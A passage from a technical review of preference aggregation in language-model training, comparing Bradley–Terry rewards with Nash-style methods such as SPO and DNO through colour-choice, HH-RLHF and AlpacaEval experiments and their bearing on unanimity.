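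Agreement among principles also has a clearer meaning than agreement among a few sampled people. Five annotators may agree by chance while the wider population is split. When a designer intends three principles to be the whole standard, there is no wider population, so a response that is better on all three is better by that standard. Giving it a lower reward is an error, whereas a reward that goes against a majority of people might protect a large minority. The designer's list can be incomplete, and a response that wins on every listed principle may still be worse in some way the list omits. But the Bradley–Terry fit does not detect such omissions, so its reversals would correct them only by chance.

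Checking for violations is also easier with principles, because a language model can cheaply label every pair under each principle. The check requires all of these labels. If the grader applies only one randomly chosen principle to each pair, the data again contain one label per pair and don't show whether the principles agree. The HH-RLHF data discussed earlier have a similar gap.

However, a grader's labels are distinct from the principles. Rawat points out that when a model labels the data, the preferences depend on whatever produced the labels rather than on a sample of people. Jha tested three language models as judges of MultiPref comparisons, without separate principles. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 44.6% of comparisons for one judge and on about 24% for the other two. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured object to a single symbol,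 one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones 47% of the time.

Such biases can create false unanimity. A grader that tends to favour the first response may do so under every principle, so the labels will agree even when the principles favour different responses. *TaP* found that language models used as annotators agreed with one another over 90% of the time, more often than people did. Some of that agreement could come from shared biases. Presenting each pair in both orders would reveal a position bias, and a pair should count as unanimous only if every principle favours the same response both times. This test would not detect other shared biases, such as a preference for longer answers, so people would still need to check a sample of the pairs that look unanimous.

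## Language-model training experiments

A reversed pair in a reward model matters only if it changes what the trained language model writes. Training experiments could test this, but most have tested other things, such as whether a policy follows the majority or how a judge rates its answers. No experiment discussed here measured how often a trained language model violates unanimity.

### Three colours and simulated annotators

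Maura-Rivero and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the preferences of simulated annotators. They prompted it for a favourite colour with text that ends just before the answer, so the response is a single word. For each of the 2,048 labels, they picked two colours and an annotator at random and recorded which colour that annotator ranks higher.

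The experiments used three copies of the model. The first became a reward model, trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second learned to earn high rewards from the first through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The third learned through Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a method related to Nash learning. SPO draws several responses from the current policy and rewards each one by its average win share against the others. Neither policy was trained with a KL penalty.

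| Simulated annotators | PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| two rank R, G, B; three rank B, R, G | R almost always | B almost always |
| two prefer R to B; three prefer B to R | B almost always | B almost always |
| one each: R, G, B; G, B, R; B, R, G | G always | each colour about a third of the time |

The first row is the earlier example in which the Borda order contradicts a majority preference. In the second row, green is removed from both the labels and the prompt, and PPO switches to blue, as the theory predicts. SPO returns the majority's choice in both rows.

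SPO's reward, like the Bradley–Terry reward, is an average win share, but it doesn't keep favouring red because it is averaged over the policy's current outputs. Suppose the policy in the first row starts by returning each colour equally often. If a comparison between two outputs of the same colour counts as half a win, red's average win share is 0.63, blue's is 0.57 and green's is 0.30. Training therefore favours red at first, mostly at green's expense. Once green makes up less than a fifth of the outputs, blue has a higher win share than red, and training moves towards blue. The Bradley–Terry reward doesn't adjust in this way, because it depends on comparisons in which green appears as often as the other colours, however rarely the policy returns it.

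The cyclic case in the third row is weaker evidence about the two aggregation rules. With unlimited data, the three Bradley–Terry rewards would be equal. With 2,048 labels, sampling noise typically separates two of them by about 0.05, and a policy trained without a KL penalty learns to always choose the colour with the highest reward, even when the gap is that small. With a penalty (β = 1) and equal starting probabilities, PPO would also return each colour about a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty or early stopping would help, but object that either would keep the policy closer to an unaligned pretrained model. A penalty would only soften the first row's result, because red's reward really is higher.

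Another difference is that PPO relied on a trained reward model, while SPO looked up each win share in a table of the labels. This probably doesn't explain the first row, because even the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward for that table ranks red above blue. But the experiment doesn't show whether SPO would keep its advantage with a learned preference model, which any realistic task would require. SPO also trained for 30 epochs rather than four, with extra measures to encourage exploration, including batches in which a tenth of the samples were colours drawn uniformly.

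None of the three cases was a test of unanimity. In the first, all five annotators prefer red to green, and both policies almost never return green. Theory predicts this for both methods, since three responses to a single prompt can effectively receive separate rewards. Kim and colleagues also list idealised forms of both methods as Pareto efficient. In the other two cases, there is no pair of responses on which all annotators agree.

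SPO had one further unanimous preference because of how its preference table was programmed. In the table, every colour in the data is certain to beat any other word, so all other words are dominated responses. The trained policy almost always returned a colour, so SPO can learn to avoid dominated responses when its preference function is correct. PPO can't be compared with SPO on this point because none of its reward model's training labels involved other words.

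### Helpfulness, harmlessness and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already studied conflicting labels in real data, though they trained only reward models, not policies. They used HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. On ordinary questions, however, it identified the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

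Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single reward. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts that x beats y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed utility levels. When raters' criteria conflict over a response, the model can express this as a wide range. A cautious designer can then score each response by the bottom 1% point of its range instead of its mean.

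All the models in the following table learned from both kinds of label.

| Reward model | Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal | bottom 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious score, which roughly halves the error rate in the categorical version with little loss of helpfulness. Predicting a range does not help by itself, since both new models do worse than the standard one when scored by their means.

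The ranges also show that the data mix two criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate that, for the normal version, the response explains 0.89 of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and only 0.53 with both.

The cautious score can introduce a new violation of unanimity. Suppose response y has a utility of 0 on two criteria, while x has a utility of 1 on the first and 10 on the second, so x scores higher on both. A normal distribution with x's mean of 5.5 and standard deviation of 4.5 has a 1st percentile of about −5, so the cautious score ranks y above x. The categorical version avoids this if its predicted distribution is accurate, because x's utility is then at least as high as y's at every percentile.

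One could also use these reward models to test unanimity, by taking the pairs in which the helpfulness and harmlessness models score the same response higher and counting how often the combined model scores the other response higher.

Later work has used the same setting to develop other remedies. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses the combined reward model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, as a baseline for a new method and reports the same two measures. Poddar, Wan and colleagues argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) that averaging over different users gives inaccurate rewards and serves some subgroups badly. According to Halpern and colleagues, personalisation methods usually describe each user by a few numbers inferred from a handful of that user's comparisons.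 Giving each user their own reward avoids much of the aggregation problem, but it doesn't help when everyone has to receive the same answer.

### Judged win rates

Studies on larger models usually measure how often a judge, typically another language model, prefers one policy's answers to another's. In an early study, Munos and colleagues trained a model to summarise text with Nash-MD. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the Nash-MD version beat an RLHF-trained version of the same model in 59.8% of comparisons.

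Many later studies compare Nash-style methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward with a constant multiple of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that SPPO, a self-play method, did better than DPO on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SPPO won 28.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for answer length.

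Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, give a more detailed account of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). They ran the practical version of the algorithm for three rounds on two open models. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o adds one of its own.
2. A grader, usually GPT-4o again, rates every response against a written rubric. The algorithm keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a large enough margin and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds.
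3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using its own latest version as the reference model.

With GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

Tsai and colleagues interpret these large gains cautiously. Every result comes from a single run in 2024, and GPT-4o served as teacher, grader and judge. They cite Li and colleagues, who found that a judge favours models trained on its own outputs much more strongly than models trained on outputs from another model in its family. In Tsai and colleagues' own runs, SPPO and an online form of DPO ended below the starting model, so they draw no conclusions about how DNO compares with either. Three changes, including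 removing GPT-4o's own answers, each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger model, and they did not run the control that would separate this effect.

Scores from other studies also show no clear winner. Tsai and colleagues report that SimPO, which keeps a Bradley–Terry reward, brought an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. INPO, a Nash-style method that uses a pairwise preference model, reached 42.6% with a model of the same size. The two methods started from different versions of Llama, so the small difference in scores is not informative.

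Even a well-controlled gain in win rate would not be evidence about unanimity or majority preferences, because a policy can win more often by giving more accurate or better-written answers, whichever rule aggregates the labels. In DNO's case, the two rules hardly differ. The grader rates each response, and ratings cannot form a cycle. For a single annotator with a consistent ranking, the maximal lottery returns the top response, and a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate reward for each response also ranks it first. The practical algorithm also uses the DPO loss, so its success cannot be credited to the properties of maximal lotteries.

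Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, come closer to computing an actual maximal lottery. Their Best-of-Nash method leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and solves a linear program for the equilibrium over those N responses. They report that this method and a faster approximation clearly improve on the starting model on three data sets, and match the win rate of a fine-tuned model on one of them, a summarisation task.

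They also prove a bound on the duality gap, which is the largest expected margin by which any opponent could beat the policy. The gap is relevant to unanimity because, by the earlier result for approximate equilibria, a policy with a duality gap of 0.01 returns a given dominated response at most 10% of the time. A high win rate against the starting model does not limit how often this happens, because a policy could beat a weak opponent every time with a response that everyone likes less than some alternative.

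The proven bound is too loose to be useful for most prompts. It is 3εC, where ε measures the preference model's error and C is one divided by the probability of the least likely response. If some response has a probability of one in a million, ε must be below about 0.0000003 for the bound to rule anything out, and the theorem then requires more than 60 million samples. Many possible responses are far less likely than one in a million. The method may still work well, but someone would have to measure its duality gap to find out.

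### Who the annotators are

In DNO, the "annotator" is a language model with a rubric, and the data do not directly include disagreement between people. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a public data set of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated those responses from 1 to 5 on how well they follow instructions and on their truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If we treat the four criteria as annotators, averaging their ratings respects unanimity, because a response better on all four has a higher average. In this case, the rubric aggregates the ratings before any reward or policy is fitted.

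Filtering the training pairs can still remove this agreement from the data. For their DPO baseline, Tsai and colleagues kept only pairs in which the better response averaged 5 and the other averaged at least two points lower. A response rated 5 on every criterion is unanimously better than one rated 4 on every criterion, but this rule discards the pair. The policy can then learn the right order only from other examples, through shared parameters.

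The choice of grader also affects the gain in win rate. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the grader with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained, the Llama policy kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral policy kept 82%. The open graders may have made worse judgments. They may also have favored different kinds of answers from GPT-4o, which still judged the final answers.

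Training still uses human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues, writing in June 2026, present a reward model fitted to pairwise labels as the standard method. They also point out that a written constitution has a similar problem, because someone has to combine different people's views about which principles to include and decide what to do when the principles conflict. When a grader applies a rubric, the people whose preferences count are therefore mainly those who wrote the rubric and those whose judgments shaped the grader. Unanimity among the criteria is weak evidence that users would agree. None of these studies shows how the largest laboratories now divide their training between human comparisons and rubric graders.

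### From an equilibrium to a trained policy

A KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could produce, so neither Bradley–Terry nor Nash training is strictly ex post efficient with one. The best penalised policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/τ), where the score is the reward in Bradley–Terry training and the response's chance of beating a draw from the policy itself in Nash training. If everyone prefers a to d, then a has the higher score under exact Nash training, and also under Bradley–Terry whenever the reward satisfies Pareto optimality. If a and d are the only responses, their Nash scores always differ by ½, so with τ = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of a over d by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model returned both equally often, the trained policy returns d 0.7% of the time. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to return d as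 a, the trained policy still returns d 87% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of ½ would have the same effect.

Halpern and colleagues report that Nash training keeps its optimal worst-case bound on average utility even with the penalty, provided we compare it only with policies that stay equally close to the reference model.

Further differences arise because training never reaches the exact optimum. In the theory behind DNO, the average of all policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. In practice, engineers select a single checkpoint, which can behave very differently from the average. In the cyclic colour example, training could move from green to red, then to blue, and back to green. The average would be close to one third each, while any single checkpoint might return one colour almost every time. Each new policy would also beat the one before it, so these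 wins are not evidence that training is approaching an equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple form of self-play and proposes a modified algorithm whose final policy, rather than an average, provably converges.

Training can also fail to find a good response. Online methods learn only from responses that the policy generates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that online DPO may take exponentially many rounds to discover an excellent response if the reference model gives it a very small probability and the penalty is weak. Even if every annotator would prefer that response to everything in the data, the policy cannot learn this until it generates the response.

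A researcher could use the formula for the penalised policy to look for unanimity violations in a trained language model. Since π(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to exp(score(y)/τ), training multiplies the probability of a higher-scoring response by a larger factor. The researcher could collect pairs on which many annotators agree, compute the probability of both responses before and after training, and check whether the preferred response's probability was multiplied by the larger factor. This works even for responses that the policy would almost never write, and it separates the effect of training from the reference model's initial probabilities. Comparing policies trained in both ways on the same labels would show whether either method reverses real agreement more often.
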